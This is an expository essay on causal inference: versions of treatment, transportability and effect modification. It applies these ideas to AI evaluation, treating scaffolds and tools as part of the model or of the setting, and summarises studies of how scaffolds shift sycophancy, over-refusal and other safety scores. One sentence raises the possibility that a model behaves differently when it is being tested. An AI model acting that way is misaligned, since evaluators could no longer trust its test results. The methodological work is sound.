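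Even a sound estimate of this kind depends on the mix of versions in the study. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that "treatment is better than control" is ambiguous when either has several versions. Suppose that five-year survival is 60 per cent after surgery, 50 per cent after standard radiation and 80 per cent after a newer form of radiation, which only 5 per cent of radiation patients get. Overall survival after radiation is then 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 80 = 51.5 per cent. A trial with this mix would correctly find surgery better on average, although the newer radiation is the best option.

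Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues (2020), in *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, suggest that researchers can relax consistency so that it only has to hold on average. The average observed outcome of people who received a treatment then has to equal the average outcome they would have had if someone had set their treatment to that level. They note that the causal conclusion then applies only to settings with the same distribution of versions as the sample. In the cycling example, a researcher could apply the 14 per cent figure only to places where about 80 per cent of the riding is on the flat.

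An effect is even harder to interpret when the versions already exist and researchers group them under one "treatment" label afterwards. VanderWeele and Hernán illustrate this with a study of 229 older adults in Chicago, counting people as lonely if they score above 35 on a loneliness scale that runs from 20 to 80. After adjustment for earlier loneliness, earlier symptoms and other characteristics, lonely people later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85). If those adjustments were sufficient, the figure would describe an odd experiment in which each person in one group is given a loneliness score drawn at random from the scores above 35 among similar people, and each person in the other group is given one drawn from the scores of 35 or below. VanderWeele and Hernán acknowledge that nobody could realistically do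 this. They add that researchers who don't know what the underlying treatment is will find it hard to judge whether they have adjusted for everything that matters.

### Can a causal diagram solve the problem?

In a footnote to their 2014 paper, Pearl and Bareinboim describe Hernán and VanderWeele's analysis as a special case of their own theory, citing a 2011 commentary by Maya Petersen. If they are right, selection diagrams, which mark where two populations may differ, already cover versions of treatment.

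The cycling trial supports this, provided someone records the terrain. A researcher can then add terrain to the diagram as a variable, with an arrow from riding to terrain and another from terrain to weight loss. The selection node points at terrain because the two places differ in how much of the riding is on hills. The transport formula has the same form as the one for the drug that lowered cholesterol, and it weights the outcomes for each terrain by how common that terrain is among riders in the new place. The surgeon example also needs a variable for the patient's risk, with arrows to both the choice of surgeon and death. These arrows would show that the researcher has to adjust for risk as well as for surgeon.

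Pearl (2010), in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, argues that the consistency rule is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and needs no alteration even when versions of a treatment have side effects on the outcome. He says researchers should put warnings about such side effects into their diagrams or equations, where others can inspect them. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, takes the same structural approach to the debate over obesity and to other causes that experimenters cannot manipulate.

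A diagram can help researchers predict the effect of a version that nobody has tried. Suppose terrain affects weight only through the energy that riders burn, the trial recorded that energy, and nothing unrecorded influences both energy and weight loss. A researcher could then measure how much energy people burn on a sandy track and predict the effect of riding there, provided the trial included riders who burned similar amounts. The assumption of a single route fails in Hernán and Robins's example, because diet and exercise may affect Zeus's heart by routes other than his weight.

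None of this is possible if nobody recorded the terrain. The data then contain only riding and weight loss, so the difference in terrain appears as an unexplained difference in how people respond to riding. A selection diagram represents this with a selection node on the outcome itself, which means the trial result can't be used without further assumptions.

Suppose researchers find an effect of 14 per cent in the trial and later learn that 80 per cent of the riders used the flat part of the path, but not which ones. If flat rides have no effect, the effect of hilly rides must be 14/0.2 = 70 per cent. If hilly rides have no effect, the effect of flat rides must be 14/0.8 = 17.5 per cent. So in a town with only hills, the effect could be anything from 0 to 70 per cent, even if we assume that riding never stops anyone from losing weight. A larger trial would estimate the 14 per cent more precisely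 but would hardly narrow this range. Researchers who did not know that terrain mattered would have no reason to calculate a range.

Pearl and Bareinboim therefore seem right about the logic, and Hernán and VanderWeele seem right to warn about unknown versions. A researcher can draw terrain in a diagram only if she suspects it matters, and can adjust for it only if she has data on it. For someone deciding whether to rely on a published result, the warning will often matter more, because published data may not record which version each person got. Researchers can still examine how far their conclusions depend on there being no hidden versions, and *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing so.

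### How narrowly to define a treatment

One remedy is to define the treatment more narrowly. "Riding 30 miles a week on hills" allows fewer versions than "riding 30 miles a week". But Schwartz and colleagues point out that this makes the result harder to generalise. For example, a town planner in a flat area could not apply the results of a trial of hilly rides.

Narrow definitions also leave less data for each version of the treatment. If 1,000 riders are spread evenly over ten routes, each route has 100. An estimate that 30 per cent of the riders on one route lost weight would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with about 3 if all 1,000 had used that route.

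No one can remove every ambiguity from the definition of a treatment. Hernán and Robins note that a study of running doesn't need to specify whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise round the park, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference. They ask only that "no meaningful vagueness" remain. Researchers have no test for this, so they rely on expert agreement, which later evidence may overturn. In pragmatic trials, investigators deliberately leave parts of the treatment open so that the versions reflect ordinary practice. The result is then useful wherever practice is similar.

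How broadly to define a treatment depends partly on who will use the result. Goetghebeur and colleagues illustrate this with an example based on a trial in 31 maternity hospitals in Belarus, which offered some mothers a programme to encourage breastfeeding. The "treatment" could be the offer of the programme, taking part in it, starting to breastfeed, or breastfeeding for three full months. A health authority can only make the offer, so it needs to know the effect of the offer across all the ways mothers respond to it. A mother deciding whether to start, or how long to continue, needs to know the effect of a narrower treatment. Even the narrowest treatment has a vague comparison, because "not breastfeeding for three months" covers everything from never starting to stopping a day early.

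Researchers can also keep a broad treatment and specify how people come to get each version. VanderWeele and Hernán take an example from a 2008 study in which Taubman and colleagues asked how much heart disease there would be if everyone exercised at least 30 minutes a day. Under one rule, people who now exercise less increase to exactly 30 minutes. Under another, each of them gets a duration drawn at random from the durations of similar people who already exercise 30 minutes or more. Everyone meets the target under both rules, but the second usually involves more exercise, so it may have a larger effect.

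In the appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, VanderWeele (2018) later proposed a general test of whether a treatment is specific enough. A hypothetical intervention is well defined if specifying it, together with the state of the world and the laws of nature, fixes a single outcome, or a single probability distribution of outcomes, for each person in the population. The intervention doesn't have to be feasible. Changing one genetic variant and nothing else is fairly clear, even if nobody can yet do it. Making a town ten degrees colder is unclear, because the wind, the air pressure and the weather in neighbouring towns would also have to change, and they could do so in many ways. Even an ordinary action such as "take pill A" is ambiguous if taking the pill in the morning has a different effect from taking it in the evening.

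In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong adds that, besides the effect of interest being well defined, the intervention has to be a suitable means of identifying it.

Whether a treatment passes VanderWeele's test depends on both the population and the outcome. If the time of day a pill is taken matters only for people with a certain condition, "take pill A" is well defined in a population where nobody has that condition. A coarser outcome can also help, since two versions that lead to slightly different blood pressures may still leave each patient on the same side of 130 under either version. Obesity, the original example of a vague cause, is much less vague for some outcomes than for others. Hernán and Robins consider employers who see an applicant's photograph and decide whether to offer an interview. The treatment is then obesity as the employer perceives it, and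 how the applicant became obese may make no difference.

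## Is a scaffold part of the treatment or a feature of the setting?

Suppose two accounting firms are each thinking of replacing model *m*₀ with model *m*₁. The first firm wrote its own scaffold and will keep it, along with its tools, system prompt and token budget, whichever model it uses. The second firm subscribes to a finished agent, so it has to change suppliers to change models, and the new supplier's scaffold, tools and filters come with the new model.

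Both firms want to know the effect of changing models. At the first firm, the scaffold is part of the setting, much like age in the example of the two cities. At the second, the scaffold changes along with the model, so it is more like the terrain in the cycling trial. Whether a scaffold belongs to the treatment depends on the question and on what fixes the configuration.

Causal researchers developed these ideas for drugs, diets and surgeons, and the causal literature does not apply them to scaffolds. The classification rule, the deployment formula and the table that follow are therefore extensions of the theory, not published results.

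### What fixes the configuration

In *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, VanderWeele (2009) says that an effect modifier must not be an effect of the treatment. He allows that this condition may not be strictly necessary, but warns that methods that hold a consequence of the treatment fixed tend to give biased estimates, as happened in the cholesterol example.

This condition suggests classifying a configuration by whether it would change if we changed only the choice of model and let everything else follow as it would in practice. If it would change, it is a version of the treatment. Otherwise it is a feature of the setting, and it is also an effect modifier if the gain from the new model depends on it.

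Under the rule, a scaffold chosen because of the model is a version, even if the scaffold is older than the model. If a supplier owns three old scaffolds and pairs each new model with whichever gives it the best score, the scaffolds are versions because the choice among them depends on the model. The rule applies to each component separately. If the first firm keeps its scaffold but its engineers rewrite the system prompt to suit *m*₁, the scaffold is part of the setting and the prompt is a version.

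Developers often tie a model to a scaffold before any customer sees it. *DCAS* (2026), a study of command-line agents, notes that most papers on such agents report scores from a single scaffold, typically the one in which the developers trained the model. Every fine-tuned model in the study did worse in at least one other scaffold, and the fine-tuned models' scores varied more between scaffolds than those of their base models. Such a published score measures the model and scaffold together. The first firm, which would run the model in its own scaffold, can therefore learn less from it than the second firm, which would buy both.

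Whether differences between scaffolds count as information or as error also depends on the question someone is asking. If a model happens to suit a particular scaffold, that is information for someone buying the two together but error for someone ranking models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores (from 0 to 1) that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994, depending on the benchmark. For rankings of the models alone, the same data gave values between 0.148 and 0.841.

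Adding tasks would do little to make model rankings more reliable. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153, because every new task would be run with the same two scaffolds.

The first firm also wants to know whether a ranking from someone else's scaffold will hold in its own. Hardy and colleagues estimate how closely two scaffolds agree when they rank the same models on the same tasks, again on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. These estimates are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and the 95 per cent interval for the lower one runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Hardy and colleagues also count one network at two reasoning-effort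 settings as two models, so what they call a model already includes a small part of the configuration.

An evaluator worried about misuse may instead want the result in the best configuration anyone could build. A buyer may want to compare two models in the same mix of configurations, say 30 per cent chat and 70 per cent agent, regardless of what their suppliers would normally provide. VanderWeele and Hernán define effects of this type, in which researchers assign versions of a treatment according to a distribution chosen in advance. Because the buyer chooses the mix, the configuration no longer depends on the model.

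### The average outcome in deployment

Suppose a firm uses model *m* for all its work. Its average outcome has the same form as the one for patients and surgeons:

E\*[*Y*] = sum over *w* and *v* of *P*\*(*w*) × *P*\*(*v* | *w*, *m*) × E[*Y*(*m*, *v*) | *w*]

The first factor is the share of the firm's cases that have features *w*. The second is how often configuration *v* handles those cases when the firm uses model *m*. The third is model *m*'s average result on those cases in that configuration, which a test could measure.

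We derive the formula by sorting the firm's cases by their features, and then by the configuration that handled them. By arithmetic, the overall average outcome is the sum of the group averages, each weighted by the group's share of all cases, *P*\*(*w*) × *P*\*(*v* | *w*, *m*). Consistency, applied to each configuration separately, implies that the observed average in a group equals the average of *Y*(*m*, *v*) over the cases in that group.

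Replacing that average with a test result requires the same two assumptions as the surgeon example. The first fails if accountants give the agent jobs that look easy and nobody records how easy they looked. The second fails if, for example, the model behaves differently because someone is testing it.

The classification rule concerns the middle factor, *P*\*(*v* | *w*, *m*). At the first firm, the configuration does not depend on the model, so this factor is the same for *m*₀ and *m*₁. The firm can therefore treat the configuration as another feature of the case and use the ordinary transport formula. At the second firm, replacing *m*₀ with *m*₁ changes both the middle and last factors.

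A test in a single configuration gives the last factor only for that configuration. An evaluator can still reweight the results to match the firm's tasks, but this partial correction may not be better than none.

### A correction that makes the estimate worse

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often two models break a firm's confidentiality rules. Staff can use either model in a chat window or as an agent that opens files and sends messages. Some tasks are routine and others involve sensitive client data. These invented figures give the percentage of tasks on which each model breaks a rule:

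| | Chat, routine | Chat, sensitive | Agent, routine | Agent, sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Model B | 2% | 6% | 2% | 8% |

The evaluator tests both models in chat, with equal numbers of routine and sensitive tasks. Model A breaks rules on (1 + 5)/2 = 3 per cent of tasks and model B on 4 per cent, so A looks safer.

At the firm, 80 per cent of tasks are routine and the rest are sensitive. The agent handles 70 per cent of each kind, whichever model the firm uses. An evaluator who knows the task mix but has only the chat results can correct A's rate to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 per cent. The true rate also depends on how A behaves when the agent handles the task. A breaks rules on 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7 per cent of routine tasks and 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20 = 15.5 per cent of sensitive ones, so its overall rate is 0.8 × 1.7 + 0.2 × 15.5 = 4.46 per cent.

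| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat test, equal task shares | 3% | 4% |
| Corrected for tasks only | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Corrected for configuration only | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| Actual deployment | 4.46% | 3.08% |

For model A, correcting only for tasks moves the estimate further from the true rate, from 1.46 to 2.66 points too low. The original test had too many sensitive tasks, which raised A's rate, and left out the agent, which lowered it, so the two errors partly cancelled out. Reweighting the tasks removes only the first error. Correcting only for configuration leaves too many sensitive tasks in the test and gives 8.6 per cent, almost twice the true rate.

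The ranking also reverses. A looks better than B by one point both before and after the correction for tasks, but in deployment B is better by 1.38 points. An evaluator who saw the ranking survive reweighting might wrongly take that as a sign that it was sound.

The correction for tasks does help with model B, reducing the error from 0.92 to 0.28 points, because B behaves much the same in chat and as an agent. But the evaluator has no agent results, so they cannot tell which of the two models the correction helps.

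The safer choice also depends on which tasks the firm gives the agent, not just how many. Suppose the agent still handles 70 per cent of all tasks, but staff keep every sensitive task in chat. A's rate is then 2.5 per cent and B's is 2.8, so A is the safer choice after all. If the share stays the same but staff send every sensitive task to the agent, A's rate is 5.3 per cent and B's is 3.2. The middle factor of the formula therefore has to depend on the task's features, just as the death rate in the surgical trials depended on which surgeons operated on which patients.

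Scaffolds affect some models much more than others. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) compares three leading models in four scaffolds, using 180 transcripts rated by coders who didn't know which scaffold had produced them. A scaffold that prompted the model to help users check its answers raised one model's rating for such help to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a map-reduce scaffold lowered models' safety rates on a truthfulness benchmark by 1 to 38 percentage points. An evaluator therefore can't measure a scaffold's effect on one model and apply the same adjustment to the rest.

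Scaffolds can also change which tasks a system gets right without changing its average score much. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84 per cent probability that task-specific variation is greater between scaffolds than between models. If they are right, two scaffolds with the same benchmark score could perform quite differently on a firm's own mix of tasks.

### When nobody records the configuration

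Suppose the firm's records show which tasks were sensitive but not whether staff used chat or the agent. Model A broke rules on 5 per cent of sensitive tasks in the test, but it breaks them on 15.5 per cent at the firm. Judging by the records, the same model is doing the same kind of task and breaking rules more often.

The firm is in the same position as researchers who never recorded the terrain in the cycling trial. In a selection diagram, the selection node points at configuration, but nobody can hold configuration fixed without a record of it. The node then in effect points at the outcome itself, and reweighting by task cannot remove the difference.

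The records also can't show whether the firm should change its software. The 15.5 per cent rate could come from the agent or from clients whose sensitive requests are harder than those in the test. If the agent is the cause, the firm could lower the rate by keeping sensitive tasks in chat, but this might have no effect if the cause is harder requests.

Vishwarupe and colleagues make a related argument with two hypothetical clinical systems built on the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other uses a scaffold that makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone could not distinguish the two systems. Vishwarupe and colleagues write deployed behaviour as *B* = f(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model's weights, *S* the scaffolding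 and *C* the context, including users, tasks and oversight. They conclude that testing *M* is not enough to determine *B* unless *S* and *C* are fixed or irrelevant.

This seems right, but it treats scaffolding and context alike, and an evaluator often can't correct for them in the same way. If a test includes enough sensitive tasks, reweighting its results can correct for a different task mix, but reweighting chat results can't show what happens when the model can send messages.

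If the firm already uses model A, it can avoid the transport problem by counting how often A breaks rules. That gives 4.46 per cent without any record of configurations. The count does not help the firm decide whether to switch to model B, which has never run there.

Otherwise the evaluator may only be able to give a range. Suppose she has tested both models in both configurations but doesn't know how much the firm uses the agent. With the firm's task mix, A's rate must lie between 1.8 per cent (all chat) and 5.6 per cent (all agent), and B's between 2.8 and 3.2 per cent. If the agent's share is the same for both kinds of task, B is safer whenever that share exceeds about 29 per cent, so a rough estimate of usage could be enough to choose between the models.

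She can conclude much less if she knows that the agent handles 70 per cent of tasks but has never tested it. The chat tasks contribute 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54 points to A's rate, and the agent's tasks could contribute anything from 0 to 70. To get a useful range, she would have to assume a limit on how far the agent's behaviour can differ from the chat model's. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* gives a method for turning such a limit into an interval for the target effect, but the interval is only as trustworthy as the assumed limit.

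### Classifying the differences between test and deployment

Besides differences in the cases and in the treatment, a third class of differences between test and deployment is in how people measure the outcome. An evaluator might count every breach she finds in a transcript, while the firm counts only those that clients complain about. The models may then behave identically in both places and still get different scores.

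| Difference | Usual class | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Task mix | Population | Staff give the new model different tasks because it is new or better |
| Users | Population | The new model attracts different users |
| Scaffold | Setting, if the firm keeps it when it changes models | Version, if it comes with the model or someone chooses it to suit the model |
| Tools | Setting, if every model gets the same ones | Version, if the supplier provides them with the model |
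| System prompt | Setting, if every model gets the same text | Version, if engineers rewrite it for each model |
| Token budget | Setting, if the limit is a fixed number of tokens | Version, if the supplier sets the limit, or the firm limits spending and the models' prices differ |
| Safeguards | Version, if each developer supplies its own filters | Setting, if the firm runs one filter on every model |
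| Answer format | Measurement, if it affects only how the grader reads a finished answer | Part of the configuration, if the model gets different instructions |
| Scoring rule | Measurement | Part of the configuration, if the model can see the rule or gets feedback from it |

An item labeled "setting" in the table can be an effect modifier, but only if the difference between the models depends on that item.

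The same rule explains the exceptions for tasks and users. If accountants give harder jobs to a new model because they trust it more, the task mix depends partly on the model, and the formula needs *P*\*(*w* | *m*) in place of *P*\*(*w*). A firm's total number of mistakes could then rise even though *m*₁ makes fewer mistakes than *m*₀ on every kind of job.

Tools need care because they connect the configuration to the environment. Permission to open a client's files is part of the configuration, while the state of the files is a feature of the case. If a firm's files are scanned receipts, a test in which the agent opens tidy spreadsheets matches the firm's configuration but not its cases.

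The entry for token budgets depends on what the firm holds constant. A limit of two million tokens per job is the same for every model, but a limit of five dollars buys fewer tokens from a more expensive model, so changing the model also changes the token budget.

Answer format can fall into two classes at once. Asking the model to pick a letter from four options gives it a different instruction than asking it to write a report, and the grader applies a different standard. An evaluator can separate the two effects by collecting answers in both formats and having one person judge them all by the same standard.

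A change in measurement alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose clients notice all of model B's breaches but only half of model A's, perhaps because more of A's occur while the agent is working unsupervised. The firm's complaint record would then show 2.23 per cent for A and 3.08 per cent for B, although A breaks more rules. But such differences are often the easiest to correct, because an evaluator who has kept the transcripts can rescore them under the firm's rule without running either model, whereas a new configuration requires new runs.

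### Is the distinction only bookkeeping?

Pearl and Bareinboim regard the analysis of compound treatments as a special case of their theory. Someone who agrees might see no point in classifying a configuration as either a version of the treatment or an effect modifier, because the deployment formula sums over both *w* and *v*, and the configuration would be just another variable in the sum.

Labeling a scaffold as part of the treatment or as a feature of the setting makes no difference to the calculation when the evaluator has tested every model in every configuration on every kind of task, and knows how often each combination occurs in deployment. The label matters when some of this information is missing, because answering different questions requires different data.

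VanderWeele's 2009 article distinguishes effect modification, in which a treatment's effect differs between groups, from interaction, in which the effect changes when someone also sets a second variable. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* illustrates both with weekly attendance at a religious service. Researchers might ask whether attendance affects people born in Australia differently from people born in Egypt, without imagining they could change anyone's birthplace. Or they might ask what would happen if people both attended services and became wealthier, which involves two interventions.

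Effect modification can occur without interaction. In one of VanderWeele's examples, a drug for high blood pressure works differently in people with different hair colours because a gene influences both hair colour and the response to the drug, so dyeing a patient's hair would not change the drug's effect. Nilsson, Bonander and colleagues (2021), in *A directed acyclic graph for interactions*, use a similar example with weight-loss surgery and warn that a simple analysis would wrongly suggest an interaction between surgery and hair colour.

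Conversely, changing a second factor can alter a treatment's effect even when subgroups that differ on that factor show the same effect. VanderWeele describes a trial of a diet drug for obese children in which the drug lowers final weight by 12 units if every child exercises a lot and by 7 if every child exercises little. But children who eat more sugar also exercise more, and sugar weakens the drug by as much as exercise strengthens it. When researchers compare the children as they are, the drug lowers weight by 10 units both in those who exercise a lot and in those who don't, even though making every child exercise a lot would raise the effect to 12.

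An evaluator could make the same mistake with scaffolds. Suppose that switching from *m*₀ to *m*₁ reduces errors by 10 points at firms whose scaffold includes a checklist and by 4 points at firms without one. If the firms with checklists also keep tidier files, and *m*₁ is better than *m*₀ mainly on tidy files, then the checklist, like hair colour, predicts the larger effect without causing it. The 10-point figure may still be a good prediction for another firm that already has a checklist and similar files. But a firm with untidy files would not get that reduction by installing a checklist along with the new model.

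An evaluator who treats the scaffold as part of the setting only has to compare the two models where that scaffold is already in use. If she treats it as part of the treatment, she has to find out what happens when someone changes it. VanderWeele shows that this generally requires controlling for common causes of the second variable (here, the scaffold) and the outcome, even in a trial that randomly assigns the main treatment. The two approaches give the same answer when no such common causes remain, for example because researchers have adjusted for all of them.

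AI evaluators can avoid this problem by running both models on the same files, with and without the checklist. Evaluators who use existing results lack this protection, because the people who ran the models chose scaffolds for their own reasons. Hardy and colleagues note that many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing from the data they use, so even a careful statistical analysis has to rely partly on assumptions about the missing combinations.

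The label also affects what it means to credit a result to "the model". Suppose, in the confidentiality example, that one supplier sells model A only as a chat assistant and another sells model B only as an agent. On the firm's mix of tasks, A breaks rules 1.8 per cent of the time and B 3.2 per cent. A firm choosing between these products should prefer A, although B was safer when both models ran in the same mix of chat and agent use.

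The 1.4-point gap can't be divided uniquely between model and configuration because the two interact, and whether the change of model helps or harms depends on which change comes first. Replacing A with B in chat adds 1 point, and then moving B into the agent adds 0.4. If A is moved into the agent first, that adds 3.8 points, and then replacing A with B takes away 2.4.

An ordinary causal diagram would not show whether the model and the configuration interact, because it would have an arrow from each to the outcome either way. Nilsson and colleagues propose a second diagram that replaces the outcome with the size of the treatment's effect. In this diagram, an arrow from configuration means that the configuration changes the effect.

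If using the agent added 2 points to both models' rates on every kind of task, the second diagram would have no such arrow. To predict either rate, the firm would need to know how much staff used the agent, but it would not need this to choose between the models. Similarly, in Hardy and colleagues' formulas, a scaffold that helps every model equally does not affect their ranking, and only the part of its effect that differs between models matters.

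### External and construct validity

Researchers who study how to train AI models have made a similar distinction in different terms. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, consider experiments that stand in for ones too expensive to run. Their treatment is a change to a model's training recipe, such as adding mathematical texts to the training data. They write the effect of treatment *a* on outcome *y* under recipe *ψ* as *τ*(*a*, *y*; *ψ*).

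A stand-in can replace the treatment *a*, the outcome *y* or the recipe *ψ*. Researchers who can't afford to train a large model twice might try the mathematical texts on a small one, which replaces *ψ* with a cheaper recipe, *ψ*′. The result has external validity if *τ*(*a*, *y*; *ψ*) = *τ*(*a*, *y*; *ψ*′), meaning that the same change has the same effect under both recipes. If the researchers instead use a cheaper treatment, *a*′, they need *τ*(*a*, *y*; *ψ*) = *τ*(*a*′, *y*; *ψ*), which König and colleagues call construct validity. The same term applies when *y*′ replaces *y*. On this account, construct validity means that a study using the stand-in still addresses the original causal question, while external validity means that the answer to that question holds elsewhere.

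König and colleagues take their example of a changed treatment from privacy research. To learn how much private text a model leaks after training, researchers often train a finished model further on that text, going over it several times. The original training typically covers each text only once, and the model often forgets what came early. König and colleagues conclude that these experiments tend to overestimate leakage, even though researchers run them on the model they care about. An evaluation can mislead in the same way if it tests the deployed model in a different configuration from the one used in deployment.

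As an example of a changed outcome, they cite methods that estimate a model's benchmark score from a small subset of the questions. These methods fail for the best-performing models, which developers most want to identify.

The classes in the table correspond roughly to these terms, although König and colleagues write about training, not scaffolds. A difference in cases or in a fixed scaffold threatens external validity. A different version of the treatment or a different way of measuring the outcome threatens construct validity. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues had already linked unrecorded versions of a treatment to construct validity. They placed influence between people under external validity because it depends on who else is in the study.

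König and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two kinds of validity "can be blurry", since both involve some form of generalisation. With scaffolds, the line is much clearer once we know who will use the evidence. Suppose a benchmark compares *m*₀ and *m*₁ in the same scaffold. The firm with its own scaffold plans to make the same change of model in a different setting, so it needs evidence that the difference between the models holds across scaffolds like its own. The firm that buys finished agents would be changing the scaffold along with the model, because each product has its own. It could not learn how the two products compare from evidence that the models rank the same way in many shared scaffolds.

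## How much do scaffolds and answer formats change measured safety?

The confidentiality example used invented figures to show that a scaffold can change how safe a model looks. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras measured such changes by giving the same test questions to six models in four configurations. Because the questions stayed the same, the task mix can't explain the differences he found. He registered his hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data, a total of 60,112 scored answers.

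The models, all in their February 2026 versions, were Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Two of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. BBQ has 800 questions that test whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA has 817 about common misconceptions. The third benchmark has 500 opinion questions that test sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. The fourth has 500 requests from XSTest and OR-Bench. A model should refuse 125 of them and answer the other 375, which only sound dangerous.

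In the direct configuration, the model answers in a single call. The ReAct scaffold lets it alternate between reasoning and calling tools for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's draft, and the first copy may revise it once. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into sub-questions, answers them in separate calls, and combines the results in a final call.

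### Small averages and large opposite effects

Across all the benchmarks, 75.9 per cent of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1 per cent under ReAct, 75.0 per cent under the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6 per cent under map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the safe share by 7.3 points (95 per cent interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. The other two scaffolds lowered it by 0.8 points each. Gringras had decided in advance that differences within 2 points were too small to affect a decision about deployment.

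The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Change under map-reduce, all benchmarks | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | Non-sycophantic answers, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 points | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 points | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 points | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 points | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 points | no usable data | no usable data |
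| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 points | 11.0% | 29.8% |

On the same sycophancy questions, switching from direct calls to a map-reduce scaffold lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8. The average change across the five models was 0.4 points, so someone who saw only the average would conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy. Opus's lead over Llama shrank from 38 points with direct calls to 2.4 under map-reduce, where GPT-5.2 scored highest.

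A scaffold can also have opposite effects within a single benchmark. Some BBQ passages contain the answer to the question, while for others the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. The multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy from 96.8 to 98.6 per cent on the questions without an answer and lowered it from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent on those with one. A firm that used this scaffold to summarise personnel files would get fewer stereotyped guesses but more refusals to state what the file says.

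Gringras also calculated that the choice of benchmark accounts for 15.1 per cent of the variation in all the answers and the choice of scaffold for 0.5 per cent. A share of variance is a poor guide to the size of an effect on yes-or-no outcomes. About 74 per cent of all answers were safe, so the variance of a single answer is about 0.19 (0.74 × 0.26). The variance among the four configurations' averages is about 0.0009, roughly half a per cent of that, even though one of the four lowers measured safety by 7.3 points.

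If a scaffold makes some models safer and others less safe, the effects can cancel out and leave the scaffold with no share of the variance. Suppose two models each answer safely half the time, and a scaffold raises one to 70 per cent and lowers the other to 30. The average under the scaffold is still 50 per cent, so the scaffold's share is zero. The interaction between model and scaffold, which captures the opposite changes, accounts for only 4 per cent of the variance. In Gringras's data, DeepSeek's safety rate on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points between configurations.

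The benchmark's larger share mostly reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks. With direct calls, the models answered safely on 90.8 per cent of the BBQ questions and 33.8 per cent of the sycophancy questions. That gap would exist even if scaffolds and benchmarks did not affect which model looks safest.

A model's overall safety score may depend heavily on the mix of tests behind it. Gringras used generalizability theory, which separates the sources of variation in a score, to estimate the reliability of the models' overall averages, the same kind of figure that Hardy and colleagues gave for model rankings. His estimate is 0.251, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879. At the bottom of that range, the current ranking would be no guide to the ranking on a new set of scaffolds and benchmarks, while at the top the two would largely agree. The calculation uses only five models,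 too few to narrow the range, and leaving out the sycophancy questions raises the estimate to 0.58. The result gives no reason to base a release decision on an overall safety score, though it doesn't prove that such scores are useless.

### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Much of the damage from map-reduce seems to come from a detail of how the scaffold passes text between calls. An invented BBQ-style question reads, "A nurse and an engineer both missed the meeting. Who forgot about it?" The options are (A) the nurse, (B) the engineer and (C) the passage does not say.

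The scaffold first sends the whole question, with its options, to a call that writes sub-questions, such as "Why might each person have missed the meeting?" It then sends each sub-question to a separate worker call. The workers receive neither the original question nor the options, so they have no indication that "the passage does not say" is an acceptable answer, and one may speculate that engineers are forgetful. The final call receives the original question and its options along with the workers' answers, and may choose (B) because of those answers.

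Gringras checked this by recording the input to each call in 150 map-reduce runs. Signs of answer options appeared in 75 inputs to the splitting step, 75 inputs to the final step, and only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers.

He then tested a variant that gives every worker the options and tells it to consider them. Five models answered 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, with these numbers of safe answers:

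| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Opus lost 32 safe answers under map-reduce and regained 29 of them (91 per cent) when the answer options were restored. DeepSeek and Mistral regained about two-thirds of their losses, GPT-5.2 40 per cent and Llama none. Missing options therefore seem to explain much of the loss for some models but not for all. The variant that restored the options also changed the workers' instructions, which may account for some of the recovery.

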